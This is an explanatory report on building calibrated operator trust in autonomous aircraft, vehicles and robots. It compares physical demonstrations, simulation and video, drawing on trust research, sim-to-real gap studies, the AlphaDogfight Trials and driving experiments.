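# Building Operator Trust in Autonomous Systems Through Physical Demonstrations

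## What calibrated trust is and what a demonstration can do for it

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out without a person controlling each step. Aircraft, road vehicles, boats and spacecraft now carry such systems, and most still have an operator, a person who supervises the machine, directs it or can take over from it. How much the operator does may change within a single trip. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and signals a remote operator to steer it through the one-lane stretch.

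Operators of autonomous systems repeatedly decide whether to leave a task to the machine, and they sometimes rely on it too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much of the later research draws on, describes examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

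A physical demonstration is one way to inform the operator's decision. Developers or armed forces run the autonomy on real hardware, in a real environment, while the people whose trust is at issue watch or supervise. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do at the task and in the conditions at hand. An operator who expects too much should therefore trust the system less after the demonstration.

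### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Someone who already knows the outcome or has nothing to lose does not need to trust the agent.

*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a US Air Force handbook for flight testers, instead uses a definition from organisational psychology, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See prefer to define trust as an attitude because a researcher who equates it with an intention or a behaviour cannot separate its effect from those of workload, self-confidence and lack of time. In the psychological model they borrow, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances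 allow, with those other factors also influencing the process.

The Department of Defense treats trust as a personal matter that varies with experience, training and personality, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. The qualities it lists under trustworthiness include effective performance, safety, security, reliability and the ability to report problems the system cannot handle. From here on, trustworthiness has a narrower meaning, which is how well the system performs a given task under given conditions, so the same machine has different levels of trustworthiness for different tasks and conditions.

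Reliance is what the operator does: leave the task to the system, or take it over.

A self-parking car shows how trustworthiness, trust and reliance can differ. Suppose it parks straight between the lines in 19 of 20 attempts in a dry car park, and in 12 of 20 when snow hides the lines. Those success rates are its trustworthiness. The owner's trust is her attitude towards the parking function, and her reliance is whether she uses it. She may trust it completely and still park by hand because the automatic manoeuvre takes a minute and other drivers are waiting. With her arm in a sling, she may use it despite serious doubts. When the first snow falls, the car's trustworthiness drops immediately, but her trust may well stay where it was in summer.

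The number of takeovers does not show how often operators doubted the system, which is one reason why measuring trust during a run takes more than logging the controls. Low reliance does not prove that operators misjudged the system either. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) repeats an account of SWORD, an armed robot that US forces deployed to Iraq in 2007. The robot was fully operational, yet soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had caused unexpected movements and they did not trust it to function safely. If the robot was still liable to move without warning, the soldiers' low trust was about right and should not be classed as undertrust, and the robot needed repair more than a better demonstration.

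Lee and See add two properties of trust that can't be seen in its average level. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An operator's trust has poor resolution if they are almost as confident in a system that succeeds 60% of the time as in one that succeeds 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. For example, a crew might be right to trust an aircraft to follow its route, but wrong to trust it to land until the crosswind drops.

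### A test with three probabilities

Trust, understood as an attitude, shares no units with a success rate, so the two can't be compared directly. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, avoid this problem by treating trust as an estimate of a probability. Let A be the probability that the automation succeeds at a task, M the probability that the operator succeeds at it manually, and T the operator's estimate of A. On the simplest definition, the operator overtrusts the automation when T is greater than A and undertrusts it when T is less than A.

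T is hard to measure, though, so Okamura and Yamada move to a definition that rests on choices. It needs a fourth quantity, S, the operator's estimate of their own success rate:

- Overtrust: T > S, and M > A. The operator thinks the system is better at the task, and it is worse.
- Undertrust: T < S, and M < A. The operator thinks the system is worse, and it is better.

An observer can infer the first half of each line from behaviour but needs test data to determine the second half. An operator who hands over the task presumably thinks the system will do it better, and one who keeps it presumably thinks the opposite. The table shows three cases for an operator who judges their own ability correctly, so S equals M.

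| System's success rate (A) | Operator's own rate (M) | Operator's estimate of the system (T) | Choice | Expected failures in 100 tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Leaves it to the system | 20, against 10 by hand | Overtrust |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Does it by hand | 10, against 5 with the system | Undertrust |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Leaves it to the system | 5, against 20 by hand | Wrong estimate, right choice |

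The last operator underrates the system by ten points and loses nothing by it. This is undertrust on the simple definition, but on the definition by choices there is nothing to correct as long as conditions stay the same. If fog brings the system down to 0.75 and the operator still puts it at 0.85, the operator is now overtrusting, and a programme that checked choices only in clear weather would not have revealed this risk.

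Operators can overtrust a system because they underestimate themselves. Suppose a system succeeds at a rate of 0.80 and its operator at 0.90. The operator knows the system's rate exactly but puts their own at only 0.70, so they hand over the task and get twice as many failures as they would by doing it themselves. The definition classes this as overtrust, but watching the machine would not correct it, because the operator's error is about their own ability. They need to see their own score. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, applies the test to pilots who supervise software in a dogfight and can take over at will, but uses one figure for both the pilot's ability and the pilot's opinion of it, which leaves out this case.

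A sensible decision also depends on more than success rates. Operators may reasonably accept a somewhat worse result to get on with other work, as Taylor's pilots have to. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying M by a coefficient that reflects how inclined the person is to do the task manually. With a coefficient of 0.8, the first operator in the table has an effective manual rate of 0.72, below the system's 0.80, so leaving the task to the system becomes the right choice. The adjustment seems fair, but somebody has to set the coefficient, and a low enough one would make almost any reliance count as correct. A missed pothole and a collision also count equally in these rates, so a programme with dangerous failures should probably run the comparison separately for each kind of failure.

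*Between map and maze*, a review of writing on trust in healthcare AI, raises a more basic objection, that speaking of overtrust and undertrust implies a universal standard for how much trust a system should get. The three-probability test partly answers this by using a local standard, which is how well this operator would do the same task in the same conditions. But the test requires agreement on what counts as success, which is easy for finding potholes and much harder for flying an intercept sensibly.

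### Where the runs take place

Test teams can estimate a system's success rate in several settings. In pure simulation, software models the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings, and a team can run very large numbers of cases, sometimes faster than real time. With hardware in the loop, real components such as the onboard computer run on artificial inputs from a simulator. A surrogate platform is a real vehicle used in place of the one that will enter service. The Department of Defense suggests moving from simulated physics to small uncrewed aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, and only then to the final platform. In an operational trial, the intended users operate the final platform on realistic tasks. Teams also combine settings. In live-virtual-constructive testing, a real aircraft can meet opponents that people fly in simulators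 (virtual) and others that software generates entirely (constructive). The Department of Defense regards simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement, partly because a system can behave differently in simulation than on the physical platform, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. It also cautions that results from surrogates may not carry over to the final vehicle. This report uses "physical demonstration" to mean a test on a surrogate or the final platform.

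### Evidence and persuasion

A physical demonstration both supplies evidence about the machine, which bears on A, and changes what the operator believes, which is T. Planners tend to speak as if the first led to the second. The Department of Defense, for instance, expects testing to establish trustworthiness and trustworthiness to help establish trust. It leaves the personal side of trust for military leaders to manage through education and training.

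Some evidence links trust in a robot to its performance. Hancock and colleagues pooled the experiments on trust in robots that they could find up to 2010. Of all the factors they compared, the robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, with an average correlation of 0.34. The correlations for characteristics of the human (0.09) and of the environment (0.11) were not distinguishable from zero. The data came from only ten papers, and a correlation of 0.34 is low enough that people could often trust a robot that performs badly or distrust one that performs well.

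Okamura and Yamada's experiment shows that people can keep relying on a system after being shown that it has become less reliable. They recruited people online to inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and inspecting the image themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable for the first six checkpoints of the main phase, then dropped to 50% when a thunderstorm reduced visibility. An on-screen indicator showed the drop. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time. Yet in the group that had only the indicator, the share of manual inspections rose from 15% to 22%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In another group, a message appeared beside the button after repeated poor choices, warning that the choice might not be a good idea, and the manual share rose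 from 17% to 63%.

This result calls for caution because 78 of the 194 participants did not get far enough to be counted, and automatic inspection was the faster option under a time limit, though both groups had the same limit. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that clearly displayed, accurate information will correct an operator's reliance by itself. The same can happen at a test range. Telemetry from a hundred good runs does nothing for a crew that never sees it, and Taylor notes that a poor interface can lower trust even when the autonomy behind it performs well.

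Persuading operators without giving them evidence is the easier mistake to make, because everyone leaves pleased. A developer might stage a rehearsed flight on a calm day, along a route it selected, for the squadron that will get the aircraft. The crews may leave with far more trust in the system. But a system that succeeds 80% of the time will complete one such flight nearly as often as a system that succeeds 95% of the time, so the crews have learned very little about which of the two they have, and nothing about how it handles wind or a lost radio link.

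The crews also saw only the automation's performance, which Lee and See define as what it does. Lee and See distinguish performance from process (how the automation works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and observe that people readily infer one from another. A crew that sees a smooth landing may therefore infer how the aircraft lands, and may be wrong. Trust based on only one of the three also tends to be fragile, so the first bad landing could reduce the crew's trust more than it should.

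To claim that operators' trust is calibrated, a programme needs a measure of that trust and independent evidence of how the system performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a study of how people rely on AI advice, states that assessing calibration directly means comparing the two. The study lacked such independent evidence, so it asked participants whether their own trust seemed well matched to the system, but an overtrusting operator would presumably answer yes.

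Someone planning a demonstration therefore needs three records: the system's success rate in the conditions that matter, the operators' estimate of that rate before and after, and the operators' own success rate at the same task. The last is easy to forget because the event is meant to be about the machine, but without it nobody can tell whether handing over the task was a mistake. Okamura and Yamada point out that trial operations can supply it. An event may also look very different in these records from how it felt. Suppose a crew arrives believing that the system succeeds 95% of the time, watches it struggle, and leaves believing 82%. If the true figure is 80% and the crew manages 90% by hand, the crew will now keep the task, and the demonstration has worked even if its sponsor thought it went badly.

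## Deciding which claims simulation can settle

An operator who relies on an autonomous system is accepting several separate claims about what it can do. A crew that leaves a landing to the aircraft is counting on it to hold the centreline in a crosswind, to detect a vehicle on the runway, and to abandon the approach in time if something goes wrong. Simulation can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another. Sorting them before booking a test range leaves more physical runs for the claims that simulation can't settle.

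### What simulation does better

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran one driving scenario both in a simulator and on a test track. In the scenario, a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They ran 1,294 variations in the simulator, changing when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. The track tests used a dummy on a motor-driven platform, and eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, running all 1,294 variations on the track would have taken about 52 half-days, not counting setup.

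Running many simulations matters most for rare events. Only 2% of the simulated variations brought the car too close to the pedestrian, and those cases followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed. A simulated crash also harms nobody, so a team can simulate an engine failure just after take-off as often as it likes.

Simulation can also repeat a run exactly, so engineers can change one thing and attribute any difference in the result to it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes this as impossible with real robots. Teams should still check that their own set-up repeats runs exactly. When Fremont and colleagues ran identical simulations five times, the car's path varied because the driving software or its connection to the simulator behaved differently each time.

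### How a simulated pass becomes a real failure

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given policy performs in them. A policy is the software that turns sensor readings into actions. If J is the policy's expected performance, the performance gap is |J(simulation) − J(reality)|. This gap may be small for a crude simulator if the policy tolerates the differences from reality, and it may be large even for a simulator with realistic graphics.

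Errors in a simulator do not necessarily average out, because a policy trained there can learn to exploit them and score well with manoeuvres that work only in the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that feedback makes the problem worse, because each action changes what the system senses next and a small discrepancy can grow.

Dynamics, meaning how the machine moves under forces, is the most familiar source of simulation error. Simulators usually treat a vehicle as a set of rigid parts with fixed properties. They rarely model the battery, although motor torque depends on its voltage, which drops under heavy load and varies with temperature and age. A drone that clears a wall in simulation may lack the thrust to clear it with an old battery on a cold morning. Turbulence is even harder to simulate, because tiny differences in the starting conditions lead to different outcomes. On the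 test track, Fremont and colleagues' car turned less sharply than it had in simulation, possibly because the simulator misrepresented a slight uphill slope.

Sensing errors can be more misleading. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) notes that many simulations give the software the exact position of every object. Others add random noise of a fixed size, whereas real errors depend on light, temperature and surfaces, and tend to persist from one reading to the next. Persistence matters because software often averages its readings. If 100 position readings each have an independent error of about 1 metre, their average is off by about 10 centimetres, but if a GPS signal bouncing off a building shifts all 100 by the same metre, the average is still off by a metre. A drone that passes every simulated run with independent errors can therefore still hit a wall when its errors persist.

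Delays have a similar effect, because the software acts on a world that has already changed. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a drone that detects objects about 30 times a second, plans 10 times a second and updates its 3D map only twice a second. At 10 metres per second, the drone travels 5 metres between map updates. A simulator that pauses the world while the software computes removes some of this delay. Many simulators also model motors as responding instantly and radio links as never dropping a message. Developers can add back the delays they know about. *Beyond Binary* (2026), which concerns robot hands, measured the lag of its touch sensors on the real hardware and added it to the simulation.

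Contact is difficult to compute, so simulators simplify the shapes of objects, their friction and the way they deform. For vehicles, this affects simulations of landing gear on a runway, tyres on wet gravel and a spacecraft docking. The clearest numbers come from robot arms. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), one policy put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts and 3 of 9 real ones. Low real scores on the bin tasks came largely from the robot knocking the bin out of place, because the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one. In *Beyond Binary*, the developers stopped using sideways force on the fingertips as a signal because the simulator's estimates of it were unreliable. Watching a simulation may not expose such faults, since *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns that simulated movements can look plausible while being inconsistent with real physics.

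People are usually the crudest part of a simulation. Simulators give them preset movements and a few basic reactions, and a policy can come to depend on these. If simulated pedestrians always stop when a car creeps forward, a policy that creeps forward will pass every simulated run but can fail when a real pedestrian keeps walking. A test track solves only part of this problem, because a dummy on a motorised platform is also a model of a person. In one of Fremont and colleagues' track runs, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and drove on.

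A simulation contains only the faults that somebody put into it. In a real machine, parts wear and heat up, and motor controllers limit current to protect themselves. Engineers often add safety stops to the real machine but forget to add them to the simulated one. When a protective function alters a command, the result may then be one the policy never encountered in simulation. Physical runs can reveal such problems even if nobody predicted them, though a week of trials won't show the effects of a year of wear.

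### Valid for a stated purpose

Simulation specialists consider a model valid only for a stated purpose, and comparisons of simulated and real robot trials show why. Given so many sources of error, asking whether a simulator is "realistic enough" in general makes little sense.

| Comparison | Simulated success against real success | Order of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 Bench | 9 to 31 percentage points higher for every policy | Carries over |
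| DREAM | Mostly 7 to 14 points lower | Carries over |
| SimFoundry, stacking dishes | 34%, 64% and 0%, against 100%, 100% and 40% | The weakest policy is last in both |

*DREAM* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation, and their errors were in the opposite direction from those in SO-101 Bench. A planner therefore can't apply a standard discount to simulated scores. Yet all three simulators helped distinguish better policies from worse ones.

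A developer choosing between two versions of the software only needs to know which performs better, but an operator deciding whether to hand over a task needs the system's actual success rate to compare with their own. Suppose a system succeeds 95% of the time in simulation, and the operator succeeds 90% of the time by hand. If the simulator were as optimistic as the one in SO-101 Bench, the system's true rate would be between 64% and 86%, and the operator should keep the task. An operator who relied on the simulated rate would overtrust the system, even if the simulator had correctly identified it as the best version.

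Fremont and colleagues' simulator was also useful for finding dangerous cases. They ran seven of its test cases on a track, for 23 runs in total. Of the 8 runs predicted to be unsafe in simulation, 5 were unsafe on the track, including one collision. Of the 15 predicted to be safe, 14 were safe. In the other run, the car's centre came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. These results make the simulator a good guide to which cases to test on the track, but Fremont and colleagues judged it too inaccurate to support guarantees about the real car.

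### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a competition to find out whether software could learn to dogfight, as a first step towards flights in real aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White et al., 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a simulated arena for eight teams. The teams' agents fought the laboratory's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and one another in May 2020. Heron Systems, a small company, won the three-day final that August. Its agent then fought an F-16 weapons instructor, call sign Banger, who flew with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five engagements from neutral starting positions, mostly with accurate head-on gun attacks as the aircraft first met.

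Johns Hopkins APL said the trials aimed to increase trust in autonomous air combat, so it's fair to ask what a pilot could have learned from the 5-0 score.

The agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which no sensor provides in flight. Aviation Week's *DARPA* lists several other simplifications. Each aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a 1-degree cone 3,000 feet long rather than by firing a gun, so the agent never had to decide when to fire. The simulation also left out the training rules against passing within 500 feet of another aircraft or shooting from nearly head-on. Both sides routinely broke these limits, but Banger said that the habits he had formed by training under them held him back and that the agent exploited this.

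Some of the conditions favoured the human. Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the g-forces of hard manoeuvring, and he could change tactics between fights while the agent could not learn. So the simplifications leave the result of a real fight unknown, rather than showing that the agent would have lost.

The trials supported the narrower claims that software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres within a year and that Heron's agent was the best of the eight in that arena. They did not show that the agent could track an opponent with real sensors, fly a real F-16 as precisely as the simulated one, or win while obeying the training rules. They also provided no direct evidence about supervision, because Banger was the opponent and never had to decide whether to take over.

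DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that perfect information was unrealistic, but still present the results as one way to build people's confidence in automated counterparts. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, the DARPA programme manager, set a test of persuasion when he told Aviation Week that he would call the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent looked intelligent and creative. After losing, Banger said he could not honestly claim to distrust the AI's fine control of the aircraft in a gun attack. But that control depended on the agent knowing exactly where he was, so its aim in a real aircraft remained to be tested. DARPA later flew dogfighting software in the X-62A.

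### SimVerity

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li et al., 2026) measured how often a task that passes in simulation also passes on real equipment. It tested an AI agent on typical smart-home tasks, mainly switching lights, where a failure harms nobody and a team can run hundreds of trials.

Researchers ran matching scenarios in the SimuHome simulator and in a real home, and applied the same success criterion to both. The figure of interest is the false clearance risk, the probability that the real run fails given that the simulated run passed. A camera provided an independent check because a device's own status report can be wrong. Before each session, they tested whether the camera could reliably distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. If it could not, they recorded the trial as an abstention, never as agreement. Changing daylight invalidated several sessions this way, which shows that physical measurements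 are not automatically sound.

All 240 light trials in the main comparison passed in the simulator. The real results depended on what "success" meant:

| Success criterion | Real failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The system had reported the command complete when checked | 240 |
| The software reported the correct light state when checked | 20 |
| The camera showed the correct light state when checked | 42 |
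| The light reached the correct state after settling | 0 |

Every light eventually switched off. The camera recorded 42 failures because those lights were still on when checked, up to a quarter of a second after the command to switch off. That delay is trivial for a lamp but could be serious for a cutting tool. *Physical AI* calls this kind of mismatch an objective gap, in which a simulated success would not count as one in reality, and recommends checking the success criterion against physical outcomes.

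Zhan and colleagues then ran stored trials through a second simulator, S5-HES. On 160 physical trials, the two simulators agreed whenever both could produce a result. S5-HES runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not assess the 40 trials with a check after 0.05 seconds. Of the other 120, it passed 21 that the camera showed had failed. Requiring both simulators to agree lowered the false clearance rate from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because those 40 trials dropped out; the second simulator detected no failures that the first had missed. Two simulators that leave out the same physical process will agree even when both are wrong, so a programme that cites several simulators should check whether they share assumptions.

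Real measurements could predict some of the failures. The team calculated failure rates for each kind of success and action from earlier trials, then applied them unchanged to a new task in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. The passes to be checked in this task came from the home's real control software with virtual devices attached. In all eleven sessions, the predictions beat a baseline that ignored the kind of success. But in seven of the eight later sessions, a plain record of how long each device had taken predicted failures better than the calculated rates did.

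The failure rates should not be generalized, because the prediction results come from one home and the failures were short delays in ordinary lights. At two other sites, 200 trials produced no false clearances on reported completion, reported state or final state, because the control software waited for the device to confirm. The sub-second cases could not be judged from the camera footage at those sites.

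### The case for relying mainly on simulation

Some developers would answer that these complaints apply to poor simulators, and that good ones now agree closely with reality. There is evidence for this. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a simulator trained on data to generate video of the results of a robot's actions. Its ranking of eight policies nearly matched that of a real-world leaderboard and took 100 hours of computing on a single high-end graphics processor. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 for its results. Simulation was also key to training drones that beat human champions in real races. Physical trials also have a serious weakness, since a few dozen runs in good weather may miss a failure that a million simulated runs would have found.

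This is a good argument for doing most of the searching and comparing in simulation. It is a weaker argument for using simulation to estimate success rates, because correlation ignores any constant error. If a simulator scored every policy 30 points too high, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a real case, in which a simulator's results correlated at 0.86 with a robot policy's real results across different conditions but underestimated how often the policy succeeded.

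Simulation also cannot establish its own accuracy. Researchers could confirm that RoboWorld ranked the eight policies correctly only by running them on real robots, and that agreement may not hold for a new vehicle or in fog. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) argues that users of video-generating simulators usually skip this check. It proposes a five-level scale, L0 to L4, on which a simulator's pass or fail verdicts start to be valid only at L2. If simulated and real outcomes correlate poorly, adding simulated runs to a handful of real ones does not make the estimate more precise.

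### A sorting procedure

1. Write down each claim with its conditions, the physical result and a deadline. "The drone shuts down its motors" becomes "all propellers have stopped within two seconds of the command, from full throttle".
2. Decide what kind of answer the claim needs. Simulation can search for failures, provided that someone confirms the important ones. It can compare versions if earlier real runs show that its rankings carry over. A success rate for operators needs physical runs.
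3. Go through dynamics, sensing, timing, contact, other people and unmodelled faults, and mark any that could turn a pass into a failure. If none could, simulation can settle the claim. If only computing delays could, hardware in the loop may be enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) credits simulation with only partial coverage of timing and physical interaction, and none of exposure to real service.
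4. For the claims with a mark, look for paired runs, in which a team tried the same scenario in simulation and on the platform and judged both by the same criterion. Without them, treat a simulated pass as a prediction to be tested.
5. If a physical test would be too dangerous, test the parts that can be run safely, such as braking distance or detection range, and tell operators that the complete claim still rests on simulation.

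For an uncrewed aircraft, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Where to settle it |
|---|---|
| It selects the nearest permitted airfield when fuel falls below a set level | Simulation |
| The new software avoids more simulated intruders than the old | Simulation, with enough real encounters to check the ranking |
| The flight computer issues an alert within one second of losing its GPS input | Hardware in the loop |
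| It lands safely on a wet runway in a 20-knot crosswind | The real aircraft |
| It avoids a mid-air collision when the other pilot turns the wrong way | Simulation, with flight tests of detection and turning at a safe distance |

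## Choosing between a simulator, a video and the real machine

Suppose a test team has attempted 40 landings of an uncrewed aircraft on a wet runway, and 36 succeeded. To learn how reliably it lands, the crew that will supervise the aircraft could watch a few landings from near the runway, watch recordings of all 40, or supervise similar landings in a simulator. Attending in person costs the most, and it is worth the money only if seeing the real aircraft changes the crew's trust in a useful way. Experiments with cars and robots have had mixed results on whether seeing the real machine changes trust at all.

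### The same manoeuvres on a road and in a simulator

In *Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers*, Morgan, Williams and colleagues (2018) took 46 volunteers around a university campus in an autonomous Land Rover and around a simulated version of the route. The same decision-making software controlled both vehicles, and half the volunteers started in the simulator. After each turn at a T-junction, the volunteers rated their trust from 0 (none) to 10 (complete).

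The researchers expected higher ratings in the simulator because it stayed still. Ratings averaged 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 on the road. In three statistical comparisons of different kinds of turn, trust was clearly higher in the simulator for left turns out of a side road, but neither kind of right turn showed a significant difference.

This is weak evidence that the two settings are equivalent. The comparisons used 37 of the 46 volunteers, enough to detect only large effects. Nausea was one reason for the smaller sample, since only 38 volunteers completed two simulator circuits and 35 completed all three. People who feel ill in a simulator may well trust it less, so the comparison probably left out some of the people for whom the settings differed most.

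Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, ran a larger trial in the same research project. They recruited 134 people who mostly drove, cycled or walked. On the road, the drivers rode in the vehicle while the cyclists and pedestrians watched from the pavement, and members of the research team played the cyclist and pedestrian whom the vehicle met. In the simulator, everyone sat inside. The 76 people who completed at least two circuits in both settings gave these average ratings:

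| Manoeuvre | On the road | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses an empty pedestrian crossing | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Stops at the crossing for a pedestrian | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Overtakes a parked car | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Gives way to an oncoming cyclist, then overtakes | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Turns right into an empty side road | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Gives way to a pedestrian, then turns right | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Gives way to an oncoming cyclist, then turns right | 8.2 | 8.2 |

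Across the seven manoeuvres, the average rating was only 0.2 points higher on the road than in the simulator. The largest gap, at the empty crossing, was probably caused by the equipment. That crossing was the first event after the simulator started, and the initial acceleration and noise seemed to startle people. Their ratings for it rose on the second circuit.

The overtaking results matter more for someone planning a demonstration. On the road, trust was half a point higher when the vehicle gave way to a cyclist, perhaps because people had now seen that it would. In the simulator, giving way made no difference. This contrast was very unlikely to be chance. At the side road, the cyclist made a significant difference only in the simulator. Parkin and colleagues conclude that a study run only in simulation might have led to different conclusions. The simulator gave roughly the right average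 level of trust but was less dependable on how trust varied between situations, which Lee and See call resolution. An operator needs good resolution to choose when to take over.

Ratings can also miss differences in behaviour. In *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective*, Strauch, Mühl and colleagues (2019) tracked where passengers looked during manual and autonomous driving, both in real traffic and in a simulator. Passengers looked more often at the road, the steering wheel and other safety-relevant areas when the car drove itself, mainly in real traffic. Yet they reported lower trust in autonomous driving mainly in the simulator. Someone relying only on questionnaires could have concluded that real traffic made people less wary, although the eye tracking could support the opposite conclusion.

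Trust formed in a simulator may carry over to a real car. *The first impression counts* reports that the trust of 20 younger and 20 older drivers rose after one automated drive in a simulator and then stayed stable. The younger group later rode in an automated car on a test track, and their trust did not fall. This is encouraging for programmes that start in a simulator, although 20 people are too few to rule out a modest drop. Because the simulator always came first, the experiment can't show how the test track would have affected the trust of people with no earlier experience.

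### What drivers learned from real cars

In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) used real drives rather than a simulator to study how driving changed trust in different situations. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The 106 participants worked for the Dutch road authority and had never been in such a car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, a city road and a rural road, and rode as a passenger while others drove. An expert sat in the front passenger seat to explain the functions, encourage their use and prevent dangerous overreliance.

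Before the session, immediately afterwards and two weeks later, participants considered 12 situations. For each, they indicated on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the system could handle it without them taking over. Eight of the situations show the main changes:

| Situation | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance in normal traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
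| Car ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Curve on the motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer crosses the motorway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| Following a motorcycle | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.15 |

Walker and colleagues report that trust rose immediately in the first two situations and fell in the next five. The fall for rain is doubtful because the overall test for that situation missed the strict threshold they set to account for testing 12 situations.

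Averaged over all 12 situations, trust fell only from 3.3 to 3.1, so asking a single question about trust in the car would have revealed very little. The drivers' resolution changed much more. They rated normal traffic 0.58 points above a motorway curve before the session and 1.81 points above it afterwards. The change was sensible because the cars sometimes strayed out of their lane on tight curves, and most drivers had experienced this. Trust on curves was even lower two weeks later.

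How much of this came from driving is unclear. Trust in the car's ability to brake for a deer also fell, though nobody encountered one. Drivers may have inferred the limit from what they saw on the road, or the expert may have told them. The event also began with a presentation on partial automation, and no group received only the explanations. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences. Words alone can matter. In a simulator experiment recounted by Morgan and colleagues, some people received an introduction designed to raise their trust and others received one designed to lower it. Some people in the first group hit obstacles, but nobody in the second did.

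The evidence that trust became better calibrated is also indirect. Walker and colleagues judged calibration by whether each change in trust fitted the cars' known capabilities, without measuring success rates in the 12 situations. This is convincing for deer, because none of the cars could detect animals. It is less convincing for night driving, because they report no test showing that the cars drove worse in the dark, so the lower rating may have been an overcorrection. The cars also differed. Only the Mercedes could adapt to a new speed limit, for example, so no single level of trust could have been right for every "Level 2 car". A programme should name the exact vehicle and software version in its questions.

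### Robots in the room and on a screen

Researchers who study robots have compared physical and virtual versions more often, and their reviews disagree. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed the direction of results in 33 experiments. People found robots in the same room more persuasive than robots on a screen and saw them more positively. They also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. When physical robots and animated characters both appeared on a screen, people responded to them in much the same way. Li concludes that being present matters more than having a physical body.

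*Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a preprint, instead pooled effect sizes from 30 studies with 1,944 participants. It treats trust as one aspect of how people accept robots, and found no significant effect of physical presence on trust or on acceptance as a whole. The average effect on acceptance was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.16). Pooling has an advantage over counting the directions of effects, which can treat a tiny difference like a large one. But the pooled studies varied more than chance would explain, so an average close to zero may conceal some settings where presence helps and others where it does harm. None of the factors tested (type of display, field of application, the person's role and kind of measurement) explained the variation.

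*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025), another meta-analysis, covers 34 studies but does not measure trust. Its outcomes are how human a robot seems, how far people experience it as a real social actor, and how engaged they are. None differed significantly between physical and virtual robots, but the confidence interval for engagement ran from −0.41 to 0.04, which includes both a substantial effect and no effect. It probably shares many of its studies with the preprint, so the two should not count as independent confirmation. Planners can cite it to argue that virtual robots often produce similar impressions to physical ones, but it doesn't establish that they produce similar trust.

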